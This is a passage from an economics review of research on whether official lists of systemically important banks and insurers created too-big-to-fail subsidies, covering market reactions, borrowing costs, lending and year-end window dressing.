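Investors knew less at the time of the 2009 leak, which might make it a better test, but accounts of their reaction differ. *The value of being systemically important* (Kleinow, Nell and colleagues, 2014) covers the leak, the 2011 list and its 2012 update. It reports that investors reacted, though not always positively, and least to the most recent event. Allen and colleagues describe the same results as showing no market reaction to the leak and little to the official lists. A later study by Andrieș, Ongena (who also worked on the central study) and others found a small, statistically insignificant rise on the day of the leak, followed by significant losses. For the official list, they found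 negative abnormal returns in every window, highly significant in the days after publication.

None of the four studies that examine 4 November 2011 on its own finds an average gain for the named banks. That doesn't refute Moenninghoff and colleagues, who combined evidence from several dates, but the best-known naming event offers little support for the partial offset they found. Investors may also have already learned from the 2008 bailouts most of what they could have learned from any list of the largest banks.

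### National banks and insurers

Investors had more to learn about smaller banks. On 25 April 2016 the European Banking Authority published its first list of other systemically important institutions (O-SIIs), which named 173 institutions. *On Becoming an O-SII ("Other Systemically Important Institution")* (Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues, 2019) studied the 54 with suitable share prices. Their average abnormal return on the day of publication was −1.04%, which three of the paper's four statistical tests found significant. Over the seven trading days centred on that day, it was +3.26%. The paper concludes that investors worried at first about the cost of the rules, then came to see these banks as too big to fail.

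The evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the fall. The seven-day window begins before publication, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the list. The gain came from euro-area banks, while banks outside the euro area had a small, statistically insignificant loss over the same days. Excluding the largest bank in each country turned the average return over the five days after publication negative, though again not significantly.

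Most of the names were also already public. Denmark had submitted its list in June 2014, and many other countries had done so by the end of 2015. The average abnormal return on the dates of these national announcements was −0.63%, with further losses over the next five days. Andrieș and colleagues argue that investors were waiting for the official European list.

The study's most useful comparison is between banks that qualified on their published indicators and banks that supervisors added by judgement. Investors could not predict which banks supervisors would add, so those banks' share prices should show the effect of naming most clearly. Their shares fell further on the day and gained more over the next five days. Shares in banks with less capital also did better over those five days, which is consistent with investors pricing in a rescue. But government ownership, which mattered in the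 earlier study of global banks, had no significant effect here.

Insurers should give a clearer test of an implicit guarantee than banks, because investors probably didn't expect one before September 2008, when AIG became the first large insurer bailed out by a national government. *What's the Value of a TBTF Guaranty?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Dewenter and Riddick, summarizes their study of the nine insurers that the Financial Stability Board named in July 2013. Over eight announcements, from the AIG bailout to the formal naming, the insurers' shares had an average abnormal return of 11.7%, worth $17.2 billion. The riskiest firms gained most. Other large insurers in the same countries had no significant average reaction.

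This is by far the largest gain in any of the recent studies, but much of it may not come from naming. One of the eight events was the AIG rescue, which showed investors directly what a government would do. Investors also seem to have formed their views up to a year before the names came out. And MetLife, one of the nine, later fought a similar label from US regulators in court, which is hard to reconcile with the gain.

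Bond returns are a further reason for doubt. Dewenter and Riddick found that they fell by 2.5%, although a guarantee that protects an insurer's lenders should make its bonds more valuable. They also found that the riskiness of the insurers' assets, as implied by option prices, rose by about 15%. They interpret the rise in risk as moral hazard and the fall in bond returns as a sign that bondholders would bear part of the cost of the new rules. Investors seem to have expected shareholders to gain partly at the lenders' expense.

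### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of window. A short window misses slow reactions, and a long one lets in other news. For O-SIIs, changing the window turns a loss of 1% into a gain of 3%. For July 2011, the gap between named and unnamed banks shrinks from 3.07 percentage points over three days to 1.24 over five and is no longer statistically significant. Andrieș and colleagues found losses in the five trading days after the first G-SIB list, but Italy's borrowing costs passed 7% that week, so the losses may reflect fear of an Italian default more than a reaction to the list.

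Adjusting for a market index removes only part of the effect of such news, because a debt crisis hits banks harder than other companies, and harder than their past share movements would suggest. The choice of index also matters. Bongini and colleagues used national indices, in which the banks may carry a lot of weight, so a rise in bank shares also raises the benchmark. Andrieș and colleagues used a world index and regional ones. Kleinow and colleagues removed the banks they were studying from one index before using it.

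Comparing named banks with unnamed ones overstates the gain from being named if the unnamed banks lose protection, as they appear to have done in 1984. If unnamed banks instead benefit because a failing large bank is now less likely to harm them, as Bongini and colleagues suggest, the comparison understates the gain.

The average return also can't show why investors reacted as they did. A rise can mean that they expect a rescue, a fall can mean that they dislike the cost of the rules, and no reaction can mean that they already knew the news. Testing predictions about which firms should react most gives better evidence. If investors are pricing in a rescue, the weakest firms should gain most, because they are the most likely to need one. The results for insurers and O-SIIs fit this prediction, but those for the first G-SIB list do not. Among the 29 banks on that list, those with more capital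 had higher abnormal returns, with a correlation of 0.38. Bongini and colleagues explain that weakly capitalized banks would have to raise the most money to comply, which suggests that in November 2011 investors gave more weight to the surcharge than to the guarantee.

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted emergency lending to individual firms, with the stated aim of ending "too big to fail". If investors had believed the Act would achieve this, the largest banks should have lost value. Allen and colleagues followed 55 US banks as these rules were made and found that the largest reacted very little. When Congress first narrowed the emergency lending power, 11 banks had significant losses, eight of them in the sample's group of smallest banks. Allen and colleagues infer that investors still expected the government to save banks that regulators had singled out for special attention, but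 not necessarily others. This indirectly supports a naming effect, although investors may have been responding to size alone.

### What a share price can't show about safety

Shareholders can gain from changes that make a firm more dangerous. Suppose a bank owes 95 billion euros, and its assets will be worth either 95 billion or 105 billion, with equal probability. Lenders get their money back in both cases, and shareholders receive nothing or 10 billion, an average of 5 billion. The managers switch to riskier assets that will be worth either 85 billion or 115 billion, with equal probability. The average value of the assets is still 100 billion, but shareholders now receive nothing or 20 billion, an average of 10 billion. Lenders now face an even chance of losing 10 billion.

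Shares can also rise without any change in safety, or fall when a bank becomes safer. Bond prices help to tell these cases apart.

| What changes | Shares | Existing bonds | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders expect a rescue | Rise | Rise | Same, unless managers respond |
| The bank must hold more capital | Often fall | Rise | Lower |
| Managers take more risk | Rise | Fall | Higher |

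The events of 1984 look most like the first row, since the named banks' shares gained value and the ratings on their new bonds went up. The insurers look more like the third row. For O-SIIs, Andrieș and colleagues cite Bekaert and Breckenfelder (2019), who found that after national supervisors named banks, the named banks' shares fell relative to those of other banks, while their bonds rose. This matches the second row and suggests that investors expected the requirements to make these banks safer at their shareholders' expense.

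Real events can mix all three, and even a correct reading of the prices shows only what investors expected. Andrieș and colleagues used share prices to calculate two measures of bank risk around the 2016 announcement. Both rose the day after publication and fell over the next five days, but because they were based on share prices, they cannot independently show whether the banks had become safer. The price of insurance against default shows more directly what lenders expect, and Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of the list on that market in *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?*

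## Whether named banks borrow more cheaply

Borrowing costs are a more direct test for a guarantee than share prices, because a rescue usually protects lenders, while the costs of regulation fall mainly on shareholders. Analysts can use this difference to measure the guarantee. As the Financial Stability Board explains in its evaluation, they estimate a bank's chance of distress from its share price, calculate what insurance on its debt should cost if nobody came to the rescue, and compare the result with the actual price of that insurance, the credit default swap (CDS) spread. If the calculated price is 120 basis points and the actual price is 84, the 36-point difference is an estimate of the support lenders expect. The method assumes that a rescue does nothing for shareholders. If shareholders expect to benefit too, the share price makes distress look less likely than it is, and the method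 underestimates the guarantee.

The choice of lenders to study also matters. Depositors with fully insured accounts lose nothing whether or not the government rescues the bank, so the interest rates they receive are weak evidence of an implicit guarantee. Holders of junior bonds may expect losses even in a rescue. Most of the evidence therefore comes from CDS contracts on senior debt. A fall in the CDS spread can also mean that the bank itself has become safer, so the timing of the fall and the choice of comparison banks matter a great deal.

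### Insurance prices when the lists appeared

Bellia and colleagues studied how the CDS spreads of 46 European banks reacted to ten announcements: the lists that the Financial Times leaked in 2009 and 2010, the Basel Committee's scoring method of July 2011, and the seven official lists from 2011 to 2017. For each announcement, they measured how far each bank's spread moved over three days beyond the move predicted from an index of European companies' spreads.

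They reverse the sign of every change in a spread, so a fall from 100 to 95 basis points counts as +5. A positive number is then good news for lenders, just as a positive return is good news for shareholders. The table keeps this convention, with figures for senior debt in basis points and abnormal share returns in the last two columns.

| Announcement | Senior debt, named banks | Senior debt, other banks | Gap in favor of named banks | Shares, named banks | Shares, other banks |
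|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 (leak) | +1.1 | −3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8% | −1.2% |
| November 2010 (leak) | −3.7 | −18.8 | +15.0 | −2.4% | −1.8% |
| July 2011 (method) | +3.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 | +2.0% | +3.1% |
| November 2011 (first official list) | +0.1 | −13.2 | +13.2 | −1.5% | +0.6% |
| November 2012 | −0.8 | +11.9 | −12.6 | −1.1% | −1.8% |
| November 2013 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.6% | +0.7% |
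| November 2014 | −2.2 | +1.1 | −3.3 | −2.8% | −3.6% |
| November 2015 | −2.8 | −7.2 | +4.4 | −1.1% | +0.4% |
| November 2016 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1% | −0.6% |
| November 2017 | +1.5 | +1.9 | −0.4 | −0.7% | −1.2% |

The gaps at the two leaks, 4.9 and 15 basis points, are statistically significant. In 2009 about three-quarters of the gap came from rising spreads at banks not on the list, and the rest from falling spreads at listed banks. This fits the idea that a list shifts the protection lenders expect from unlisted banks to listed ones.

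The 2010 leak is harder to interpret. The gap was larger, but Andrieș and colleagues point out that the list contained the same 24 banks as the one leaked a year earlier, so investors should have learned very little from it. The leak also came eleven days before Ireland asked for an international rescue, when lenders were worried about weak banks across Europe. Bellia and colleagues repeated the analysis with controls for each bank's size and for the cost of insuring its home government's debt, and still found an advantage for the named banks at both leaks. But a crisis can hurt weak banks by more than the change in that insurance cost would predict, so some of the 15 points probably has nothing to do with the list.

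When the first official list came out in November 2011, the named banks' shares fell by 1.5%, which is only weakly statistically significant, and the cost of insuring their senior debt hardly changed. The gap of 13 basis points between named and other banks looks large but isn't significant, which suggests that a few unnamed banks in serious trouble account for most of it. There is no clear pattern after that. The unnamed banks did better in 2012 and 2014, and those differences are significant in some of the tests. Bellia and colleagues conclude that the market's response became less uniform over time, perhaps because the effects of tighter rules became more visible and partly offset the perceived guarantee.

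### National lists, deposits and bonds

The first European list of O-SIIs, published in April 2016, also had a mixed effect on lenders. Andrieș and colleagues had CDS data for 40 of the banks. Spreads rose on the day of publication, when the banks' shares fell, but dropped over the seven trading days centered on that day. The paper gives the drop as 364.71 basis points, but since it measures proportional changes, this must mean about 3.6% of the spread itself, or less than 4 basis points for a bank whose spread was 100. Over the five days after publication, spreads rose slightly if they moved at all, so the evidence that these banks benefited depends on including the days before the list came out.

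The result is stronger for deposits. Vogel (2020), in *O-SII designation and deposit funding costs*, found that German banks designated as O-SIIs paid about 30 basis points less for deposits in the period after the announcement. That would save a bank with 10 billion euros of deposits about 30 million euros a year. Vogel considers this advantage an unintended consequence of measures meant to deal with "too big to fail".

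This evidence comes closer than most to measuring how being named affects borrowing costs, because it tracks what happened after designation. It doesn't show why depositors accepted lower interest rates. They may have expected a rescue, or thought that closer supervision and extra capital would make these banks safer. If the reason was an expected rescue, the effect should come mainly from large depositors such as companies, whose balances exceed the 100,000 euros that deposit insurance covers.

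Bond prices don't show a consistent advantage. For Germany, the Financial Stability Board found that investors accepted lower yields on the traded bonds of domestic systemically important banks than on those of other large banks, with no robust sign that the advantage shrank as the reforms took effect. *Analysing funding costs advantages using European primary market bond yield spreads* (Bednarek and Roling, 2021) examined yields on newly issued bonds across Europe. Funding costs rose more for systemically important banks than for others during the crisis and fell faster afterwards, but the paper found no evidence that these banks had a funding advantage or that the reforms had raised costs. New issues may understate the difference between strong and weak banks, because a bank in trouble can wait for a better moment to borrow or may find no buyers.

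### Important banks and named banks

Regulators name banks they consider important, and lenders may expect a government to save an important bank whether or not it is on a list. If named banks borrow more cheaply than unnamed ones, this may show that a guarantee exists, but not that the list created it. To isolate the effect of being named, a researcher would have to compare the same bank before and after it was named, or compare two equally important banks, only one of which was named.

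In the United States, the G-SIBs are also the banks that dominate the domestic economy, so being important at home and being a G-SIB are almost impossible to tell apart. Europe has more variety. Some banks are very large compared with their home economy but not important enough worldwide to be G-SIBs. Deen and Dimitrov used this variety to study the CDS spreads of 32 banks from 13 countries between 2008 and 2024. Because their pricing identity multiplies the chance of default, the loss and the no-bailout probability, taking logarithms turns it into a sum that they can estimate:

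$$\log s_{it} = \alpha + \beta^\top X_{it} + \gamma\,\text{TBTF}_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $s_{it}$ is the spread of bank $i$ on day $t$, $X_{it}$ contains measures of its financial health and location, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever affected all banks that day. $\text{TBTF}_i$ is 1 if the bank belongs to the group that lenders might consider too big to fail. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the logarithm of the ratio of that group's no-bailout probability to the other banks'. The paper uses two definitions of the group: G-SIBs, and banks whose assets exceed half of their home country's GDP. The table converts the estimates into percentage differences in spreads.

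| Controls included | G-SIBs compared with others | Banks above half of home GDP compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| None | −47% | −64% |
| Whether the bank is in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal or Spain | −6% | −35% |
| Also the bank's financial health | +13% | −31% |
| Also the day | +29% | −31% |

None of the estimates of G-SIBs' borrowing advantage differs significantly from zero once the model controls for where the banks are based. Without that control, the advantage appears large because most G-SIBs have their headquarters in countries with strong public finances, where banks pay less anyway. The advantage of banks that are large at home stays significant throughout. These banks paid an average spread of 75 basis points and would have paid an estimated 110 or so without the guarantee, so the subsidy is roughly 35 basis points. This is a minimum, because lenders may also expect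 some support for the comparison banks.

The size result depends somewhat on the threshold for counting a bank as large. At 10% of GDP, most banks count as large and the advantage disappears. At 80%, few banks qualify, and the estimate is smaller and no longer significant. When Deen and Dimitrov estimated the threshold from the data, the best fit was 47%, close to the 50% they had started with.

Evidence from government finances supports the view that lenders are pricing in a rescue. A guarantee should be worth less when the government behind it is short of money. In one version of the model, the advantage of large domestic banks is about 29% when it costs 20 basis points to insure their government's debt, 7% when it costs 100, and zero when it costs almost 160. This link between the advantage and the cost of insurance is no longer significant when the model also controls for daily movements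 common to all banks, but it is significant again when each bank is compared only with itself over time. The Financial Stability Board likewise found larger funding advantages in countries with less public debt.

The 31% can't be attributed to naming, because Deen and Dimitrov drew their sample almost entirely from the O-SII list, so regulators had named the smaller banks as well as the larger ones. Their G-SIB comparison isn't a clean test of naming either, since it treats a bank as a G-SIB throughout the period, including the years before the list existed. But they also estimated the G-SIBs' advantage month by month, and it fluctuated around zero, without a trend, from 2008 to 2024. A strong naming effect should have made the advantage grow after 2011, unless the new requirements had an equal and opposite effect on spreads.

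*The influence of systemic importance indicators on banks' credit default swap spreads* also suggests that lenders pay more attention to a bank's assets than to whether it is a G-SIB. It estimates the advantage of banks that lenders perceive as too big to fail at 44 to 80 basis points, depending on the size threshold and the controls.

### Borrowing costs since the reforms

Lists and requirements arrived together, so changes in borrowing costs since the crisis can at least show their combined effect. In the United States, they seem to have made the guarantee much weaker. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that US G-SIBs paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt after the crisis than before, controlling for insolvency risk. According to the ANU College of Business and Economics, where Berndt and Zhu work, the data run from 2001 to 2022, and the probability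 that the government would not bail out an insolvent G-SIB more than doubled. In the pricing identity, a 170% increase multiplies the spread by 2.7. A rise in the no-bailout probability from 0.3 to about 0.8 would produce that increase if the chance of default and the loss without support stayed the same.

Lenders changed their minds in this way even though the Financial Stability Board published these banks' names every year from 2011. If naming the banks raised hopes of a rescue, other changes outweighed that effect. But comparing the years before and after the crisis can't isolate the effect of naming, because other things changed too. For example, Lehman's bankruptcy had shown lenders that the government might let a large firm fail, and new laws had made it easier to impose losses on creditors. The guarantee might have shrunk even more without a published list.

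In Europe, lenders' expectations of a rescue have moved the other way. The large domestic banks in Deen and Dimitrov's sample had their biggest advantage during the financial crisis and the euro-area debt crisis, when high spreads pushed it above 150 basis points at its peak. But the advantage was a smaller share of what they would otherwise have paid than it is now, probably because lenders doubted that governments could afford to rescue the banks. That share grew from about 2013 and has been fairly stable since 2016.

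Worldwide averages hide these differences. The Financial Stability Board's evaluation found that the funding advantages of systemically important banks peaked during the financial crisis, rose again in 2011 and fell after 2012, but not significantly below their level before the crisis. That earlier level may be a poor benchmark, since investors in 2006 underestimated many kinds of risk. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates the subsidy at 1.57% a year before the crisis, 2.37% between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37% since the reforms. The subsidy fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia.

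These percentages are not directly comparable with CDS spreads because they concern the cost of equity, not the interest on debt. The New York Fed's method takes the difference in share returns between the largest financial firms and somewhat smaller ones, then tests how closely each bank's shares follow that difference. The result measures how much lower a return shareholders demand from systemically important banks than from other large banks. According to the post, the analysis can't establish that the reforms caused the fall.

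Differences within a single banking group give better evidence about the reforms. Many large banks have a parent company that issues bonds and subsidiaries that do the banking. Resolution plans usually impose losses on the parent's creditors while the subsidiaries keep operating. If lenders believe the plans, they should charge the parent a higher interest rate. The Financial Stability Board found that CDS spreads on parent companies had risen relative to those on their subsidiaries since 2014. Both companies belong to the same named group, so neither the bank's importance nor its place on the list can explain the difference.

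In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, Cetorelli and Traina (2021) studied the resolution plans, often called living wills, that US law requires of large banks. Almost no unaffected US bank was similar in size to the affected ones, so the researchers built a weighted mix of other banks that resembled each affected bank before the regulation, then compared how the two changed afterward. The regulation raised a bank's total cost of capital by 22 basis points a year, or about 10% of its funding costs. The effect was stronger for banks that already scored as systemically important before the announcement.

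Most of the increase came from the cost of equity, but a separate test found that the affected banks also paid about 20 basis points more on new bonds relative to other financial firms. The cost of deposits did not change, which supports the method, because most depositors were insured and had no reason to react. Cetorelli and Traina interpret the increase as a 42 billion dollar reduction in the annual subsidy. A plan that only made banks safer would have lowered their costs. The rule also identified the affected banks as large, much as a list does, so any effect of being named must have been weaker than the effect of the plans.

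Lenders may be wrong about what governments will do. Hellwig's *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, a response to the June 2020 draft of the Financial Stability Board's evaluation, agrees that the reforms made the system safer, but not that they made it safe. It estimates that Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas might each need more than a trillion euros in cash during resolution. If he is right, the higher spreads on parent companies show that lenders expect governments to follow a procedure they may abandon in a crisis.

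Hellwig also thought the evaluation took too narrow a view of what capital does. Shareholders in a heavily indebted bank resist raising more capital because part of the benefit goes to existing lenders, and they would resist even if nobody expected a rescue. Low capital then makes the bank's losses more damaging to everyone else. If a bank with capital equal to 2% of its assets loses 1% of those assets, it must cut its assets by half to restore the ratio, unless it raises new capital. A bank with 20% capital would need to cut its assets by only about 5% after the same loss. Removing the borrowing-cost subsidy would therefore not be enough by itself to make banks safe.

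### When a name is news

A list may change lenders' minds mainly about borderline banks, as the models of constructive ambiguity suggest. That could reconcile much of this evidence, but it is an inference from studies that differ in their methods, countries and types of debt.

In an invented example, lenders think the government would rescue a bank it considers critical 70% of the time, and any other bank 20% of the time. Insurance against default would cost 120 basis points if no rescue were possible. Before an official list names two banks, lenders are 90% sure that the government considers the first critical and 40% sure about the second.

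| | Chance of rescue before | Spread before | Chance of rescue after | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously important bank | 65% | 42 | 70% | 36 |
| Borderline bank | 40% | 72 | 70% | 36 |

The obviously important bank has the larger subsidy before the list appears, but it gains only 6 basis points from being named, while the borderline bank gains 36. A study of G-SIBs might therefore find no naming effect even though lenders are confident of a rescue, and a study of lesser-known banks might find a large one. This would explain why the 2009 leak moved spreads but most later lists did not, and why German O-SIIs gained on deposits while European G-SIBs show no extra advantage.

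Bellia and colleagues came close to testing the explanation by looking separately at eleven banks with scores near the 130-point cut-off. In November 2011, the senior debt of banks on the official list but not on the leaked lists did better than that of banks whose status had not changed, by about 5.6 basis points a day over three days. The result is only weakly significant. BBVA, the only bank to drop off the list in 2015, did worse by 1.4 basis points a day, and the French group BPCE, the only one to drop off in 2017, did worse by 1.2. Because each of these results depends on a single bank, any other news about that bank on those days would look like an effect of the list.

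Some results fit poorly with the idea that listing a bank creates an implicit guarantee. The 2010 leak moved spreads more than the 2009 leak, although it repeated the same names. Commerzbank and Lloyds left the list in 2012, and insurance on the junior debt of departing banks became cheaper, although losing a guarantee should have made it more expensive. Bellia and colleagues suggest that lenders believed these banks were becoming less risky. The banks that joined that year had no measurable benefit. Among O-SIIs, Andrieș and colleagues found a significant share-price reaction only for the larger banks, although being listed should have been bigger news for the smaller ones. Germany's O-SIIs, for example, include Deutsche Bank, whose importance was obvious without a list.

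The two lists' requirements could also explain part of the difference. G-SIBs must have large amounts of loss-absorbing debt, which makes lenders more aware that they may lose money. Many O-SIIs faced weaker requirements, and in some countries the label brought no extra capital requirement. Lenders to an O-SII may therefore have learned that the bank was important but little about how they would share in its losses.

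Vogel's 30 basis points cannot be directly compared with the 22 that Cetorelli and Traina found, because the first figure is for German deposits and the second is for the total capital costs of large US banks. Showing that naming offsets the effect of the rules on borrowing costs would require estimates of both effects for the same banks and the same kind of funding, which none of these studies provides.

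The two explanations for the O-SII results lead to different predictions. If the advantage comes from news, it should appear when a bank is first named and then persist, with later lists adding little. If it comes from weak requirements, it should shrink when national authorities make the same bank issue more loss-absorbing debt, even though it stays on the list.

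## How firms behaved after being named, and why some fought to leave the list

Balance sheets and loan records show whether the named banks' managers took more risk more directly than share prices and borrowing costs, which show what investors expected. On the whole, named banks became more cautious after 2011, although some also learned to look smaller on the day of measurement than they really were. Outside banking, several US companies fought hard to remove a similar label, which seems odd if the label came with a valuable guarantee.

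### Slower growth and more capital

In *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks*, Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) followed 97 large banks from 22 countries between 2005 and 2016. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change at banks that appeared on the G-SIB list at least once with the change at other large banks over the same years. The listed banks' assets grew by an average of 10.3% a year up to 2011 and 0.5% a year afterwards, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. Growth at the other banks dropped by 4.1 points. The gap of 5.7 points is a first estimate of how being on the list affected asset growth, and it hardly changes after adjusting for differences between the banks' home economies.

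The table gives simple averages in percent. The last column gives the adjusted estimates in percentage points.

| | Named, 2005–11 | Named, 2012–16 | Others, 2005–11 | Others, 2012–16 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of assets | 10.3 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 8.5 | −5.8 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 | +0.6 |
| Return on equity | 9.9 | 6.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 | −3.1 |
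| Customer loans as a share of assets | 43.6 | 43.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Interest paid on deposits | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Average risk weight of assets | 44.1 | 41.5 | 52.0 | 47.5 | +4.6 |
| Bad loans as a share of loans | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | −0.7 (weakly significant) |

Violon and colleagues regard the lower return on equity as a mechanical result of the extra capital. A bank that earns 0.5% on its assets has a return on equity of 11.5% if its capital is 4.33% of those assets, but only 9.4% if its capital is 5.31%. The list had no significant effect on the return on assets. Lending also held up, despite industry warnings that tougher requirements would reduce the supply of credit.

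The named banks paid about 0.4 percentage points less for deposits than comparable banks, both before and after 2011. The study concludes that the requirements had not ended the implicit guarantee. But insured deposits are a weak test of that, and the discount would also have stayed the same if the requirements had reduced it and being named had increased it by the same amount.

The result for risk weights matters most for safety, because a rise in the average weight can mean that a bank has moved into riskier business. The average fell at both groups of banks, but by less at the named ones, and the adjusted estimate is a relative rise of 4.6 points. Capital rose relative to risk-weighted assets at both groups, and the list had no significant effect on that ratio, although it did raise capital relative to total assets. The relative rise in risk weights helps explain the difference. If it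 reflects real risk, the capital added by the list may only have kept pace with that risk.

Violon and colleagues doubt that this shows named banks taking more risk. New rules had raised the risk weights on trading assets, and named banks hold more of these than other banks do. Named banks may also have expanded commitments such as unused credit lines, which count towards risk-weighted assets but not total assets. Riskier lending should eventually have produced higher returns or more bad loans, and neither had appeared by 2016. The study can't rule out that some banks took more risk, and loan records provide a better test.

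### Whether named banks lent to riskier firms

In *GSIB status and corporate lending* (2020), Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang tested whether certifying a bank as systemically important encourages moral hazard, and whether stricter rules and supervision outweigh that effect. They studied syndicated loans (loans that several banks make jointly to one company) by 81 banking groups in the year before and the year after the first official list was published in November 2011. Named banks cut their lending to a given company by about 6% relative to other banks. The cut was 8% for risky borrowers and not significant for safer ones.

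Researchers used the 2009 Financial Times leak to check whether the official list had caused the cuts in lending. Banks that the newspaper had correctly predicted cut lending by 3% to 5%, while those it had missed cut it by 10% to 11%. The banks more surprised by the official list therefore became more cautious, the opposite of what one would expect if news of a guarantee encouraged risk-taking.

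Degryse and colleagues attribute the fall in lending more to supervision than to capital requirements. Banks that could expect a small capital surcharge reduced their lending to a given company by 6.5%, while those that could expect a large one made no significant reduction. The banks with small expected surcharges may also have cut lending because they were closer to the cut-off and could hope to leave the list by shrinking. European authorities were also making their banks raise capital ratios in late 2011, and more than half of the named banks were European, so some of the reduction may have had nothing to do with the list.

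Behn and Schramm's *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending* also used syndicated loans, but over a longer period, from 2010 to 2018. It found no effect on the overall supply of credit, but borrowers and loans became substantially less risky. The gap between the interest rates that G-SIBs and other banks charged also narrowed. Behn and Schramm take this as indirect evidence that the funding subsidy had shrunk, since a bank that borrows cheaply can lend cheaply. Violon and colleagues saw no such change in deposit costs, but large depositors and bondholders may have reacted differently from insured savers.

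The effect of the surcharge itself is clearest in the United States, where regulators phased it in between 2016 and 2019. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), in *GSIB surcharges and bank lending*, used confidential Federal Reserve records of corporate loans above $1 million. They compared how much different banks lent to the same firm, to separate a bank's decision to lend less from a drop in the firm's demand for credit. An extra percentage point of surcharge reduced a G-SIB's loan commitments by about 4% relative to other lenders. The firms' total borrowing did not fall, because they switched to banks with lower surcharges or none.

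The surcharge thus moved some risk from the named banks to other banks. In an earlier draft, Favara and colleagues report that G-SIBs also asked for more collateral and lowered their estimates of how likely their borrowers were to default. The lower estimates don't necessarily mean that the borrowers became safer. If two banks lend to the same firm and only the one with a surcharge starts to rate it as safer, the firm hasn't changed. Lower estimates also reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets, and so the capital it needs.

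None of these studies found that named banks moved towards riskier borrowers overall. But each measures the combined effect of the label and the requirements, so naming may still have encouraged some risk-taking that stricter supervision more than cancelled. Any such risk-taking appears to have undone only part of the safety gained from the requirements, but nobody has measured how much.

### Which banks shrank

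The list gives banks a reason to become less important, because a lower score brings a lower surcharge. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2021), in *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?*, examined which banks acted on it. They recalculated the scores so that one bank's score would not rise just because others shrank. The authorities announced the rules in 2011 but phased in the surcharges from 2016, so the researchers searched the banks' annual reports for mentions of the rules to decide when banks began to respond. They settled on 2015. In its report for that year, JPMorgan Chase wrote, "we took some dramatic actions to reduce our G-SIB capital surcharge".

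A revised version of the study, which the Bank of England published in 2024, covers 82 banks from 2013 to 2018. On average, G-SIBs cut their scores by 13 points relative to other banks, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But G-SIBs with below-median returns on assets cut their scores by 16 to 27 points relative to other banks, and those close to a bucket threshold reacted most strongly. The more profitable G-SIBs kept growing at much the same pace as profitable banks that weren't on the list.

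A profitable bank can meet a higher capital requirement by retaining earnings, and it would give up a lot of income by shrinking. A less profitable bank builds capital slowly and loses less by selling assets or turning away business. Between 2014 and 2018, the less profitable G-SIBs lost 4.9 percentage points of global market share, while the more profitable ones gained 1.8.

Whether this made the system safer depends on why some banks were more profitable. The 2021 version of the study combined each bank's importance with its risk of default, as implied by market prices. By this measure, the less profitable G-SIBs became significantly less dangerous to the system, while the others did not change significantly. The 2024 version found that systemic risk rose more at the profitable G-SIBs during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that some of their earnings came from exposure to rare but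 large losses. Managers who counted on a rescue might choose that kind of business. But the study compares two groups of named banks, so it can't show that being named was the cause.

### Shrinking for the day of measurement

A bank can also lower its score by changing its balance sheet briefly at the end of the financial year. Ten of the twelve indicators in use before 2021 depended on the year-end balance sheet, and together they made up nearly 87% of the score. For example, a bank with a score of 240 and 500 billion euros of risk-weighted assets could cut its surcharge from 1.5% to 1% by reducing its score to 220 for the last days of December. It would then need 2.5 billion euros less capital for a whole year, even if it returned to its former size in January.

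Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated the scores of 166 EU banks every quarter from the end of 2014 to early 2020. G-SIBs' scores fell by an average of nearly 20 points at the end of the year, and some fell by more than 70. The scores of banks that did not have to report data for the list fell by only about 5 points. G-SIBs mainly cut their derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. The G-SIBs with the least capital to spare cut the most.

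Up to 13 banks benefited, ten by avoiding a higher surcharge bucket in at least one year and three by staying off the list. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the banks saved more than 31 billion euros of capital a year in total. They accept that taxes, fees based on year-end data and customers' habits may explain some of the pattern. Whatever the cause, the surcharges are too low for the risk these banks pose during the rest of the year.

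Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated the effect of the list from these other causes. Every bank faces the same taxes and holidays in December, but only a bank near a bucket threshold can get a much lower surcharge by shrinking slightly. Using data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022, they found that banks near a threshold behaved much like the others until the surcharges took effect, then began to cut their derivatives more. The list accounts for about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, or some 30 trillion euros. That is the contracts' nominal size, which is far larger than the sums at risk, and equals about 5% of the world market.

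Migueis and Peirce (2025) found much weaker signs that banks manage their scores in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*. In their sample of 40 banks, trading securities grew more slowly at banks about to cross into a higher bucket, but most of the other results were fragile. The two findings are compatible because Migueis and Peirce compared each year-end with the next, so a bank that shrinks by the same amount every December would appear unchanged.

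Garcia's and Naylor's teams both favor changing the measurement, and in March 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on ways to weaken the incentive for brief reductions. Averaging the data over the year would make such reductions much less rewarding.

Year-end shrinking is also evidence about the value of the label. Violon and colleagues point out that a bank could try to grow onto the list to gain a stronger guarantee, but the three banks shrank each December to stay off it. They may have kept most of the guarantee while avoiding the surcharge, because a bank that slips under the cut-off for a few days is just as important to the economy as before, and lenders may still expect a rescue.

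### Four companies that left the US list

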